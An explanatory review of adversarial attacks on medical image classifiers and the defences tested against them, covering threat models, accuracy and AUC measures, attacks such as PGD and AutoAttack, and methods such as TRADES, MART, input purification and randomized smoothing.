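# Testing adversarial defences on medical image datasets: how datasets and network backbones affect accuracy and robustness

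## How is the robustness of a diagnostic network measured?

Adversarial robustness in medical imaging is a diagnostic neural network's ability to keep classifying an image correctly after someone has deliberately altered it to cause an error. The alteration can be too faint for a doctor to notice. Computer scientists first found the problem in ordinary photographs and handwritten digits. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave a simple explanation of why it happens and a way to produce it that needs little computation. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, 2018) then demonstrated it in retinal photographs, chest X-rays and skin images.

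Researchers compare the many existing defences on public image datasets, mostly by the network's accuracy on untouched images and its accuracy under attack. Accuracy under attack is harder to interpret because it depends on what the attacker knows, how much the attacker may change the image, which attack the researchers ran and how they counted the results.

### The classifier and the adversarial example

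A diagnostic classifier takes in an image as a grid of pixel values and puts out one number for each possible diagnosis. These raw numbers go by the name of logits. For a network with K classes and logits z_1 to z_K, a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

The network's diagnosis is the class with the largest probability. Some tasks have two classes, such as melanoma and benign mole, and others have several, such as the grades of an eye disease. Chest X-rays often need a different arrangement because one patient can have several diseases at once. Tsai, Lin and Lee (2023) describe the usual one in *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*. The network gives each disease its own score between 0 and 1. A disease counts as present if its score passes a threshold, and an image counts as normal if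 no score does.

An adversarial example is an image slightly altered to make the network give a wrong answer. The attacker adds a perturbation δ, within an agreed size, to an image x whose true label is y, and succeeds if the network gives x + δ any label other than y.

Finlayson and colleagues built three classifiers on ResNet-50, a standard image network, to detect diabetic retinopathy in photographs of the retina, pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) in chest X-rays, and melanoma in dermoscopic (magnified) photographs of the skin. On unaltered images, their accuracy was 91.0%, 94.9% and 87.6%, respectively. After an attack that changed no pixel by more than 0.02 on the input scale, the accuracy of all three fell to 0%, and their average confidence in the wrong answers was 100%. The researchers could not see the changes by eye. *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers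 and colleagues, 2019), published later in *Science*, gives the example of a mole whose classification changed from benign, at more than 99% confidence, to malignant, at 100%.

The most likely motive for tampering with a medical image is money. Finlayson and colleagues put American health spending in 2016 at about $3.3 trillion, and cite an estimate of up to $272 billion for medical fraud in 2011. They imagine an insurer that pays for the removal of a mole only if a network confirms the need for surgery. A dishonest dermatologist could then perturb the images of borderline moles, where even an expert reviewer could hardly prove the network wrong. They had in mind a Florida dermatologist who received 22 years in prison after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures. A drug company could similarly perturb the scans in a trial, and an insurer could perturb mildly positive retinal photographs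 to pay for fewer operations. Submitting another patient's image would be simpler, but retinas, X-rays and skin often identify the patient, so a check against earlier images could catch the swap. A perturbation leaves those identifying features in place. In 2019, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues knew of no such attack in health care, though cruder manipulation of billing codes was rampant. They proposed storing a digital fingerprint of every image at the moment of capture and comparing it with the image that reaches the algorithm, which requires no change to the network.

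### The threat model

A robustness figure is meaningless without a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows and may do. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) defines what the attacker may do as a set of allowed perturbations around each image, and nearly everyone has since followed this approach.

Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the network. A white-box attacker can use its weights and gradients, while a black-box attacker cannot. In *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024) distinguish more cases. They reserve "black-box" for an attacker who can submit a limited number of images and read the resulting probabilities, and use "no-box" for one who cannot submit any. They also add a "gray-box" attacker, who has full access to the network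 while building a tool for generating attacks but none afterwards. They regard the black-box and no-box cases as closest to attacks on a working hospital system.

Even so, most published figures come from white-box attacks, because the aim is to find the worst case and a defence that relies on the attacker not knowing the network fails once the attacker learns it. White-box access is also more realistic in medicine than it sounds. Finlayson and colleagues point out that nearly all successful medical classifiers start from one of a handful of public pretrained networks, and that scientific and regulatory openness tends to make the architecture public.

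A norm measures the size of a perturbation δ. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the size is the largest change to any single pixel value, and every pixel may change by that much at once. Under the ℓ2 norm, it is the square root of the summed squares of all the changes, so an attacker can change a few pixels a lot by changing the rest very little. The ℓ0 norm counts the altered pixels. Tsai and colleagues used the strictest ℓ0 limit, changing only one pixel per image. A 224 × 224 colour image has about 842 billion possible one-pixel changes, so they searched with an evolutionary algorithm rather than trying them all. Most of the medical literature uses ℓ∞.

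The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest perturbation allowed. A common choice is ε = 8/255. An 8-bit image stores each pixel as a whole number from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and software usually divides these values by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, therefore lets every pixel change by up to eight grey levels, about 3% of the range from black to white. A pixel at 120 may end anywhere from 112 to 128, and a pixel at 3 may end anywhere from 0 to 11 because values cannot go below 0.

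The meaning of a budget written as a decimal depends on how the software scales pixels, which is not always from 0 to 1. In the best-known illustration by Goodfellow and colleagues, ε is 0.007, which they say equals one grey level after their network's conversion. On a 0-to-1 scale, 0.007 would be nearly two grey levels.

A change of eight grey levels per pixel is hard to see, but it does so much damage because the effects across all the pixels add up. Goodfellow and colleagues show this with a simple linear network, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and sums the results. The attacker raises each pixel that has a positive weight by ε and lowers each pixel that has a negative weight by ε, so every change pushes the sum in the same direction. The total shift is ε times the average size of a weight times the number of pixels. A greyscale image of 224 × 224 has 50,176 pixels, so at ε =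 8/255 the sum moves by roughly 1,570 times the average weight size. Random noise of the same strength mostly cancels out, and with weights of equal size it would typically shift the sum by about 7 times that size. Real diagnostic networks are not linear, but on this account they are close enough for the same argument to apply. It also explains why a network that tolerates a noisy scanner can still fail completely under attack.

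### Counting right and wrong answers

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and perturbation budget. An image that the network misclassifies before the attack counts as wrong in both measures.

Neither figure distinguishes between a missed disease and a false alarm, and in medicine the two have very different consequences. Suppose a test set holds 1,000 images, 100 of them from diseased patients, and an undefended network (one trained in the ordinary way) sorts them like this:

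| | Classified as diseased | Classified as healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Healthy | 90 | 810 | 900 |

Clean accuracy is (80 + 810) / 1,000, or 89%. Sensitivity, the share of diseased cases that the network detects, is 80 / 100, or 80%. Specificity, the share of healthy cases that it classifies as healthy, is 810 / 900, or 90%. Balanced accuracy is the share of each class classified correctly, averaged over the classes. Here it is the mean of sensitivity and specificity, or 85%.

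A network that ignores the image and labels everyone healthy would have an accuracy of 90%, one point higher than the real network. This is the majority-class rate, the accuracy of a network that always answers with the most common class. Because such a network ignores the pixels, no attack can change its output, so its robust accuracy is also 90% at any ε. Balanced accuracy reveals the failure, because it averages the network's 0% sensitivity and 100% specificity to give 50%. Tsai and colleagues faced this problem with a multi-label chest X-ray dataset, where answering "normal" every time would have given 94% accuracy, so they left the normal images out of training.

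Suppose an attack on the real network flips 40 of the 80 detected cases and 360 of the 810 cleared ones. The network still classifies 490 of the 1,000 images correctly (40 diseased and 450 healthy), so robust accuracy is 49%, sensitivity under attack is 40% and specificity is 50%. Some papers instead report the attack's success rate, which is the share of initially correct answers that it overturned. Here that is 400 / 890, or 45%. Robust accuracy equals clean accuracy times one minus the success rate. The two measures are easy to confuse, but a higher success rate means the network is less robust.

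All of these measures depend on the threshold that separates "diseased" from "healthy", but the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also written AUROC) does not. It is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. The test set above contains 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs, so an AUC of 0.93 would mean that the diseased image scored higher in 83,700 of them. Random scoring gives an AUC of about 0.5. An attack can reduce the AUC well below that by lowering the scores of diseased images and raising those of healthy ones. The white-box attacks by Finlayson and colleagues reduced it to 0.000 on all three tasks, meaning that practically every diseased image scored below every healthy one.

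A middling AUC under attack is therefore suspect. Dong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on attacked chest X-rays and measured an AUC of 0.355 at ε = 8/255. This is well above the undefended network's 0.117 but still below the 0.5 expected by chance.

Accuracy and AUC can diverge widely on the same images. In one control experiment, Finlayson and colleagues pasted patches made from real X-rays onto their chest images, without any adversarial calculation. Accuracy fell only from 94.9% to 92.1%, but the AUC fell from 0.937 to 0.539, so the network had lost nearly all ability to distinguish a collapsed lung from a normal chest. Presumably the normal chests far outnumbered the collapsed lungs, and the network kept classifying most images as normal.

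### The attacks, step by step

In almost every attack in this literature, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ, no larger than ε, that maximises the network's loss. The loss measures how wrong the output is. The standard loss is cross-entropy, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability that the network gives to the true class. The attacker raises the loss by changing the pixels, without changing the weights that were adjusted in training to lower it.

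The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, does this in one step. Goodfellow and colleagues compute the gradient ∇L, which holds for each pixel the rate at which the loss changes as that pixel gets brighter. They keep only its sign and move every pixel by the full budget in the harmful direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L)

Software then clips the result to legal pixel values, which are 0 to 255 for an 8-bit image (review: *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, 2019). On a linear model, FGSM is the strongest possible ℓ∞ attack. Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM with a large ε of 0.25 raised its error from 1.6% to 99%.

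On a deep network, the gradient at the starting image is reliable only near that image, so a single large step can overshoot. In the benchmark by Dong and colleagues, an undefended ResNet-18 that graded retinal photographs on a four-point scale kept 9.2% accuracy under FGSM at ε = 4/255 and 20.4% at ε = 8/255. True robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget, since every perturbation allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so the increase shows that FGSM missed perturbations that would have fooled the model.

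Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many short steps instead and recomputes the gradient after each:

x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign(∇L at x(t)) ]

Here α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which moves any pixel outside the budget back to its edge. The name includes "descent" because the attacker descends on the negative of the loss, which is the same as climbing the loss. Dong and colleagues use 20 steps of one grey level each. With a budget of eight levels, a pixel that starts at 120 reaches 128 after eight steps if the gradient keeps pointing upwards, and the projection then clips each further move to 129 back to 128. If the gradient changes sign at the twelfth step because other pixels have changed, the pixel goes down to 127. FGSM is the special case of a single step with α = ε.

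PGD is a much stronger attack than FGSM. With two retinal classes and a budget of one grey level, FGSM reduced the accuracy of the same type of network from 71.3% to 47.1%, and PGD reduced it to 21.3%. At eight grey levels, accuracy fell to 24.2% under FGSM and to zero under PGD.

PGD can start from the original image or from a random point within the budget, and a careful evaluator runs it several times from different points. Mądry and colleagues used 100,000 random starts on each of a few images. The runs ended at different perturbations but very similar loss values, which led them to conjecture that PGD is about as strong as any attack that relies on gradients alone. However, Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss.

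The trouble with cross-entropy is that its gradient fades as the network grows confident. When p_y is nearly 1, the gradient is so small that the computer's arithmetic can round it to zero, and PGD then has no direction to follow. A loss that Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner introduced avoids most of this by working on the logits directly. Write z_y for the logit of the true class and m for the largest logit among the other classes. The Carlini–Wagner loss is

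m − z_y

It is negative while the network is right and positive once it is wrong, and it doesn't flatten out when the softmax probabilities do.

In two-class diagnosis, cross-entropy equals log(1 + exp(m − z_y)), so it rises exactly when the Carlini–Wagner loss rises. The gradients of the two losses therefore have the same sign at every pixel, and PGD should take the same steps with either loss unless rounding has reduced the cross-entropy gradient to zero. Something like this probably happened in one of the runs by Dong and colleagues. On a two-class skin-lesion task at ε = 8/255, PGD left an undefended ResNet-18 with 12.8% accuracy, while the Carlini–Wagner attack left it with 2.1%.

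The name "CW" also covers an older attack that answers a different question. As the software manual *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) sets it out, that attack has no fixed budget. It looks for the image x′ that minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′)

where ‖x′ − x‖ is the ℓ2 distance from the original image and ℓ(x′) is a penalty that drops to zero once the network gives the wrong answer by a chosen margin. A binary search finds the smallest constant c that still yields a successful attack. The result is a distance for each image, the smallest change found that fools the network, rather than an accuracy at a given ε. A "CW" column in a table with a stated ℓ∞ budget normally means a PGD-style attack that uses the Carlini–Wagner loss.

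Square Attack does without gradients altogether. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, designed it for an attacker who can only submit images and read the scores. It begins by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each shifted up or down by ε at random. Then it repeats a simple loop:

1. Pick a square at a random position.
2. Push all the pixels in that square to +ε or −ε from their original values, with the sign chosen at random for each colour channel.
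3. Submit the image. If the gap between the score of the true class and the best rival score has narrowed, keep the change, and otherwise discard it.

The squares start large and shrink on a fixed schedule. For example, when the schedule sets the altered area to 5% of a 224 × 224 image, the square is 50 pixels on a side. The loop stops when the network misclassifies the image or the loop reaches its query limit.

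Square Attack doesn't use gradients, but it sometimes outperforms attacks that do. Dong and colleagues found that, at ε = 1/255, it reduced the accuracy of the undefended two-class retinal network to 13.3%, compared with 15.8% for the Carlini–Wagner attack and 21.3% for PGD. PGD uses strictly more information about the network than Square Attack, so these PGD runs must have missed some adversarial examples.

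That is the case for using several attacks together, and AutoAttack is the usual package. Croce and Hein assembled it from four parts:

- a version of PGD with the cross-entropy loss that chooses its own step size, starting with strides of 2ε and halving them whenever progress stalls;
- the same self-adjusting PGD with a new loss, the difference of logits ratio, aimed in turn at each of the nine likeliest wrong classes;
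- FAB, a white-box attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer;
- Square Attack, with 5,000 queries.

The user sets nothing except the norm and ε, which removes the temptation to go easy on one's own defence.

AutoAttack counts an image as correct only if the network classifies it correctly before any attack and all four attacks fail on it. The combined accuracy is therefore never higher than the lowest accuracy under a single attack, and it can be lower because different attacks succeed on different images. In Croce and Hein's tests on a benchmark of small photographs, one defended network had 79.28% clean accuracy. FAB alone left accuracy unchanged, so a test using only that attack would have made the network look perfectly robust. The other three attacks, run separately, lowered accuracy to 39.99%, 32.34% and 20.44%, and the full AutoAttack lowered it to 18.50%.

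Two-class diagnosis causes a snag here. The difference of logits ratio is

(m − z_y) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

and a network with two classes has no third logit. The version aimed at particular wrong classes uses the fourth-largest as well. A melanoma-or-benign network, or one with three kinds of skin lesion, cannot run the standard package as published, so an evaluator has to drop or replace that part. Whoever reports an AutoAttack figure for such a network should state which.

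AutoAttack is also slow. Dong and colleagues timed the attacks on their retinal images at 0.6 seconds for FGSM, 22.6 for PGD and 738.6 for AutoAttack. This is probably partly why PGD is still often used on its own.

In a transfer attack, the attacker builds adversarial examples against a substitute network and submits them to the target, hoping that both networks make the same mistakes. Dong and colleagues made PGD examples on one type of network and tested them on another. Accuracy on the two-class retinal task fell from 71.3% to 10.4% at ε = 8/255, so keeping the weights secret does little to protect an undefended network.

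Robust accuracy measured with an attack is an upper limit on the network's true robust accuracy. If the attack finds an adversarial example, the network is vulnerable on that image, but if it finds none, a better attack still might. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack is closer to the true value than robust accuracy under FGSM, but neither guarantees that the network is robust.

### Reading a results table

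Results also depend on the backbone, the main body of the network that turns an image into features for a final layer to classify. A few families recur in medical work. ResNets are stacks of convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, with shortcuts that add each block's input to its output. The number in a ResNet's name is its number of layers. Wide-ResNets have more filters in each layer. DenseNets pass the output of every layer to all the later layers in the same block. MobileNets are designed to be small enough to run on phones. ConvNeXt is a convolutional design from the 2020s with many details taken from transformers. Vision transformers cut the image into patches, often 16 × 16 pixels, and use a mechanism called attention to relate every patch to every other.

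A typical results table has a row for each method of training and a column for each attack. The one below gives some of Dong and colleagues' figures for Messidor, a set of 1,200 retinal photographs in four grades. All the attacks are white-box, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The defended networks were trained on attacked images, using two forms of adversarial training.

| Backbone | Training | Clean (%) | PGD (%) | CW (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
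|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet-28-10 | Undefended | 63.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wide-ResNet-28-10 | Adversarial training with PGD | 57.9 | 45.7 | 42.3 | 41.5 |
| Wide-ResNet-28-10 | TRADES | 58.5 | 46.0 | 44.5 | 42.8 |
| MobileNetV2 | Undefended | 48.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MobileNetV2 | Adversarial training with PGD | 44.9 | 28.3 | 25.4 | 24.2 |
| MobileNetV2 | TRADES | 43.6 | 27.5 | 26.3 | 25.0 |

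The undefended rows are best read first because they check the strength of the attacks. A competent attack at eight grey levels should bring an undefended network's accuracy close to zero, as it does here. If it doesn't, the attack is weak and the defended rows are little evidence of robustness.

Across each row of the table, accuracy falls as the attacks get stronger, and the lowest figure is the one to report. For the Wide-ResNet trained with PGD, the accuracy under PGD attack would overstate robustness by 4.2 points. Dividing this network's accuracy under the strongest attack by its accuracy on clean images gives 41.5 / 57.9 = 0.72, so an attacker can overturn 28% of its correct answers.

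The clean column shows how much the defence reduces accuracy on clean images. The Wide-ResNet's accuracy falls by 5.8 percentage points, from 63.7% to 57.9%, which is a relative loss of 9%. Papers report the loss in either form, occasionally using both in the same article.

Most such tables, including this one, omit the majority-class rate and the size of the test set. Because the four grades are unequal in size, always guessing the most common grade would score above 25%, and the label counts are needed to work out how far above. Dong and colleagues train on 960 of the 1,200 Messidor images, which leaves 240 for testing. Each test image is therefore worth about 0.4 points, and an accuracy near 42% has a standard error of about three points. On the Wide-ResNet, TRADES and plain adversarial training differ by 1.3 points, or about three images, which is too little to justify choosing one over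 the other. The 17-point difference between the two backbones is far larger than the standard error.

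## How do the defences work?

Every defended network in the Messidor table used adversarial training, the most common defence, which changes the classifier itself. Other defences leave the weights alone and instead clean the input image, take a vote over the classifier's predictions on many noisy copies of it, or reject images that look tampered with.

### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that make the average loss on the training images as small as possible. Adversarial training does the same for the worst version of each image that the budget allows. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a min–max problem:

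min over θ of the average, over training pairs (x, y), of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the highest loss an attacker can cause within the perturbation budget, and training adjusts the network to minimise it. If training brought this loss close to zero, no perturbation within the budget would fool the network on the training images, whatever attack produced it. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so PGD is used to approximate it. Training then makes the network robust to the perturbations that PGD can find, but doesn't guarantee robustness to others.

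Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with a budget of eight grey levels. One training step goes like this:

1. Take a batch of training images with their labels.
2. Move every pixel by a random amount within the budget.
3. Hold the weights fixed and run seven steps of PGD on each image, with a step size of two grey levels.
4. Run the network on the attacked images and compute the cross-entropy against the true labels.
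5. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights, and change the weights slightly to lower it.
6. Throw the attacked images away and start on the next batch.

The attacked images are no longer useful because they were generated against the previous weights, which have just changed. The next time an image is used, it gets a new random start and a new attack, so running PGD from several starts within one step has little benefit.

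Step 5 treats the attacked image as fixed, although changing the weights would also change the worst perturbation. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the loss is smooth, because the gradient taken at the exact worst case can then be used to reduce the worst-case loss. Deep networks are not quite smooth and PGD does not find the exact worst case, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on attacked images still fell steadily.

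Adversarial training with seven attack steps needs eight forward and backward passes through the network for each weight update, while ordinary training needs one. More attack steps require more passes, and adversarial training is typically over ten times slower. The finished network, however, classifies an image as fast as an undefended one.

Replacing PGD with a single FGSM step would save most of that time. This can work with a small perturbation budget, because the two attacks find similar perturbations. Mądry and colleagues found that with a large budget, the network overfitted to the narrow set of images that FGSM produces. It did poorly on clean images and had no robustness to PGD.

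Some small networks that learned their task well under ordinary training gave the same answer to every image when trained against PGD. This failure is easy to spot on balanced data, but it could go unnoticed on a medical dataset where most images are healthy, because clean and robust accuracy would both equal the share of healthy images.

### TRADES, and what β and ε do

The objective above contains no clean images, so nothing in it directly protects clean accuracy. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, separated the two aims. A network under attack makes two kinds of error: images it gets wrong anyway, and images it gets right until the attacker changes them. In the 1,000-image example of the previous section, these numbered 110 and 400. Their method, TRADES, has a term for each:

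CE(p(x), y) + β · KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′))

x′ is the attacked image, p(x) and p(x′) are the network's probabilities for the two images, and CE is the cross-entropy. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over classes k of p_k(x) · log(p_k(x) / p_k(x′)). It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal and grows as they become more different. β corresponds to 1/λ in the original paper.

Suppose a network gives an image of a melanoma a 90% probability of being melanoma, and an attack reduces that to 40%. Plain adversarial training computes the loss only on the attacked image, which gives −log 0.4, or 0.92. TRADES adds the loss on the clean image, 0.11, to β times the divergence between the two predictions, 0.55. The total is 0.66 with β = 1 and 3.41 with β = 6, a value that Zhang and colleagues used in their main tests. With β = 6, the divergence term makes up 97% of the total.

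TRADES also uses a different attack, which looks for the image that maximises the divergence, without using the label. The divergence and its gradient are both zero at the clean image, so the algorithm first adds a little random noise to give PGD a direction. Because the second term doesn't need a label, it can also use unlabelled images. This could help in medicine, where there are plenty of scans but few expert labels.

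Raising β leaves the first term as it was and makes disagreement more expensive. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a range of values and attacked it with PGD:

| β | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3 | 26.5 |
| 1 | 87.0 | 44.7 |
| 3 | 83.8 | 49.7 |
| 5 | 81.7 | 50.6 |

Increasing β from 0.1 to 1 raised robust accuracy by 18 points and lowered clean accuracy by 4. Increasing it from 1 to 5 raised robust accuracy by another 6 points and lowered clean accuracy by another 5. On handwritten digits, the full increase from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point, probably because digits are easier to tell apart. A value of β chosen on photographs may therefore work poorly on retinal images.

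When β is zero, TRADES is ordinary training. As β grows without limit, the loss is lowest for a network that gives every image the same output, since its divergence is always zero. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with points on a line, where the label flips from each interval of length ε to the next. A classifier that follows the flips makes no errors on clean points, but an attacker can change all of its answers. Always answering "positive" gives an error rate of one half, with or without an attack.

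The training ε, unlike β, sets the size of the region that the attacker can search. It doesn't appear in the clean term. With a larger ε, the worst-case divergence for any given weights can only stay the same or go up, and the network has to keep its answer steady over a larger neighbourhood of every image. In plain adversarial training, the loss has only one term, and a larger ε raises it. Mądry and colleagues found that their networks did at least as well against attacks with budgets below the training ε as at the training ε itself, but the accuracy of the network trained on handwritten digits dropped sharply just above it.

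### Should every image get the same treatment?

Both methods apply the same perturbation budget to every training image. According to *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024), a widely accepted explanation for the loss of clean accuracy is that this uniform budget distorts the decision boundary around images close to another class. Several variants therefore treat images differently, but they vary in which images they emphasise during training.

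MART (misclassification-aware adversarial training) puts more on the images that the network gets wrong. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, first trained a small network adversarially on CIFAR-10 until it classified 87% of its training images correctly. They then retrained it while leaving the misclassified 13% unattacked, and robustness fell drastically. When they spared an equally large group of correctly classified images instead, it hardly changed. The MART loss follows from this:

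BCE(p(x′), y) + β · KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′)) · (1 − p_y(x))

The last factor is large when the network gives the true class a low probability on the clean image. For the melanoma above, it is 0.1. For a melanoma that the network gives a 70% probability of being benign, it is 0.7, so the same divergence counts seven times as much. Raising β strengthens this weighted term and again leaves the first term unchanged.

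BCE here stands for "boosted cross-entropy", which adds a second penalty, −log(1 − q), to the usual −log p_y(x′), where q is the highest probability given to any wrong class. In a two-class diagnosis, such as melanoma against benign mole, q is 1 − p_y(x′), so the two penalties are equal. The boost then only doubles the cross-entropy, which has the same effect on the balance between the loss terms as halving β. Any other benefit it has on ten classes of photographs is therefore absent with two classes. MART also has no separate term for the clean image's label, so it protects clean accuracy less directly than TRADES.

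*Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (Yang, Kong and Kim, 2022) keeps a loss term for clean images but bases the weight on the probability of the true class after the attack. The images most vulnerable to attack therefore get the most regularization, whether or not the network classifies their clean versions correctly. The first melanoma, at 90% before the attack and 40% after it, would have a weight of 0.6 instead of 0.1. In the paper's tests on CIFAR-10, MART did better than TRADES under PGD but worse under AutoAttack, which is a reason to be careful with the early results for MART.

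Helper-based adversarial training, or HAT, starts from a different complaint. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022), in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, found that adversarial training pushes the decision boundary further away than it needs to in some directions, and that clean accuracy suffers for it. HAT adds a third term to the TRADES loss:

CE(p(x), y) + β · KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′)) + γ · CE(p(x + 2δ), y_u)

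The helper image x + 2δ is changed twice as much as the attacked image x + δ, in the same direction. Its label y_u is the one that an undefended network, trained beforehand on clean images, assigns to x + δ. This label is usually wrong. With a budget of eight grey levels, for example, the defended network learns to classify a benign mole as benign at eight levels and as malignant at sixteen, although a dermatologist would see the same benign mole in both images. A larger γ keeps the decision boundary closer to the clean image.

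HAT deliberately uses wrong labels to teach the network to change its prediction just outside the budget. Robust accuracy measured exactly at the training ε may therefore overstate the network's robustness, so results at larger budgets would also be useful. Sometimes the attack on the network in training doesn't fool the undefended one, in which case the helper has the correct label and pushes the boundary outwards instead.

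Another group of methods adapts the attack to each image. Friendly adversarial training varies the number of attack steps. *MMA Training* sets a separate ε for each image, according to its distance from the decision boundary, and trains on the clean version of any image that the network misclassifies. Increasing-Margin Adversarial training (IMA), designed with medical images in mind, also gives each training image its own ε. This starts small, grows as long as the network still classifies the attacked image correctly, and stops growing when the attack reaches the boundary. An obvious case of pneumothorax may end up with the full ε, while a borderline one keeps a small ε, so that the network is never trained to give one diagnosis for images that belong to another.

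MART, by contrast, concentrates on the images that friendly adversarial training tries to avoid, as *Advancing Example Exploitation Can Alleviate Critical Challenges in Adversarial Training* (2023) points out. Wang and colleagues' experiment suggests that treating hard images leniently reduces robustness, and the per-image methods give up some robustness for clean accuracy. Medical datasets have many borderline images, since there are no sharp boundaries between the grades of an eye disease, so how a defence treats hard images probably matters more for them than for photographs of everyday objects such as cats and lorries.

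MPAdvT (multi-perturbations adversarial training) varies the attack but doesn't tailor it to the image. Xu, Zhang and colleagues designed it for networks that diagnose melanoma, diabetic retinopathy and 14 chest diseases (*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Diagnostic Models by Adversarial Attack*, 2021). *Auto encoder-based defense mechanism against popular adversarial attacks in deep learning* (Ashraf, Siddiqi and Farooq, 2024) describes the method as training the network on perturbations of several sizes, made with different numbers of attack steps. Xu and colleagues reported better robustness than with ordinary PGD training. They also proposed a companion method that, like MART, gives special treatment to misclassified images.

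In principle, training on smaller perturbations adds no robustness, because a model that withstands every perturbation within the largest budget also withstands the smaller ones. If the smaller perturbations help, it is more likely because they make training easier or keep some of the training images close to clean ones.

### Cleaning the input

Adversarial training is no use to a hospital that has bought a finished classifier and can't retrain it. A cleaning step can go in front of any classifier. Dong and colleagues write the goal as a transformation ψ that minimises

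L(f(ψ(x + δ)), y) + λ · L(f(ψ(x)), y)

with the classifier f fixed. The first term rewards cleaning that restores the right diagnosis on attacked images, and the second keeps the cleaning from spoiling untouched ones. A larger λ favours the untouched images. Some transformations have nothing to train, such as JPEG compression or rounding the pixel values to fewer levels.

Ashraf and colleagues used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. They trained it to turn attacked chest X-rays back into clean ones, which should teach it to leave the perturbation out of the code. PGD cut the accuracy of their pneumonia classifiers by up to 67%, and the autoencoder recovered at most 16%.

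Cleaning an image also blurs it. A perturbation is faint, fine-grained detail, and so are many of the signs that doctors look for. Dong and colleagues note that the part of a medical image that decides the diagnosis often covers only a few pixels, which makes it easier to lose than the subject of a photograph. A filter strong enough to remove eight grey levels of adversarial detail may also remove a microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel that is an early sign of diabetic retinopathy. Overall accuracy on clean images might barely change, with the loss falling on the mildest cases.

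Diffusion-based purification uses a much stronger cleaner, a diffusion model, which is an image generator trained to remove noise in many small steps. The defender adds enough random noise to mask the perturbation, runs the model until the noise is gone, and passes the result to the classifier. Too little noise leaves the perturbation in place, while too much destroys real detail, which the model replaces with whatever its training images make likely. If most of those images were healthy, the model may replace a small lesion with healthy tissue. This is arguably worse than blur, because the image would still look sharp and a person checking it would have no warning. The method is also slow, because it runs a large generator many times for each diagnosis.

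An attacker who knows about the cleaning step can often design an attack that works despite it. Even if the step has no usable gradient, as with the rounding in JPEG compression, the attacker can use a smooth approximation of the step to estimate one.

### Voting over noisy copies

MedRDF, a defence for medical classifiers that are already trained, also uses noise. It makes many copies of the test image, adds different random noise to each, denoises them, and runs the classifier on every one. The most common answer becomes the diagnosis. A perturbation that fools the classifier on the exact image often stops working once random noise has changed the image. MedRDF also reports a confidence score, the Robust Metric, which could help a doctor decide which results to check. It was tested on COVID-19 images and on DermaMNIST, a set of small skin images.

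Randomized smoothing turns such a vote into a proof. Add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to an image, and let p be the probability that the classifier gives the commonest answer. If p is above one half, no perturbation with an ℓ2 size below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the majority answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. A small perturbation shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds overlap almost completely, and the vote can't move by more than the part that doesn't overlap. This holds for every attack, including ones that nobody has invented yet. AutoAttack can give only an upper limit on a network's robust accuracy, while the share of images that are correctly classified with a large enough R gives a lower one.

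The guarantee is small compared with the attack budgets used in this literature. With σ = 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale, which is heavy noise of about 64 grey levels, and p = 0.99, R is 0.25 × 2.33, or 0.58. On a 224 × 224 greyscale image, that covers changing 100 pixels by 14 grey levels each. Changing every pixel by one grey level has an ℓ2 size of 224 / 255, or 0.88, which is already outside the guarantee. The usual ℓ∞ budget of eight levels allows changes with an ℓ2 size of up to 7.0.

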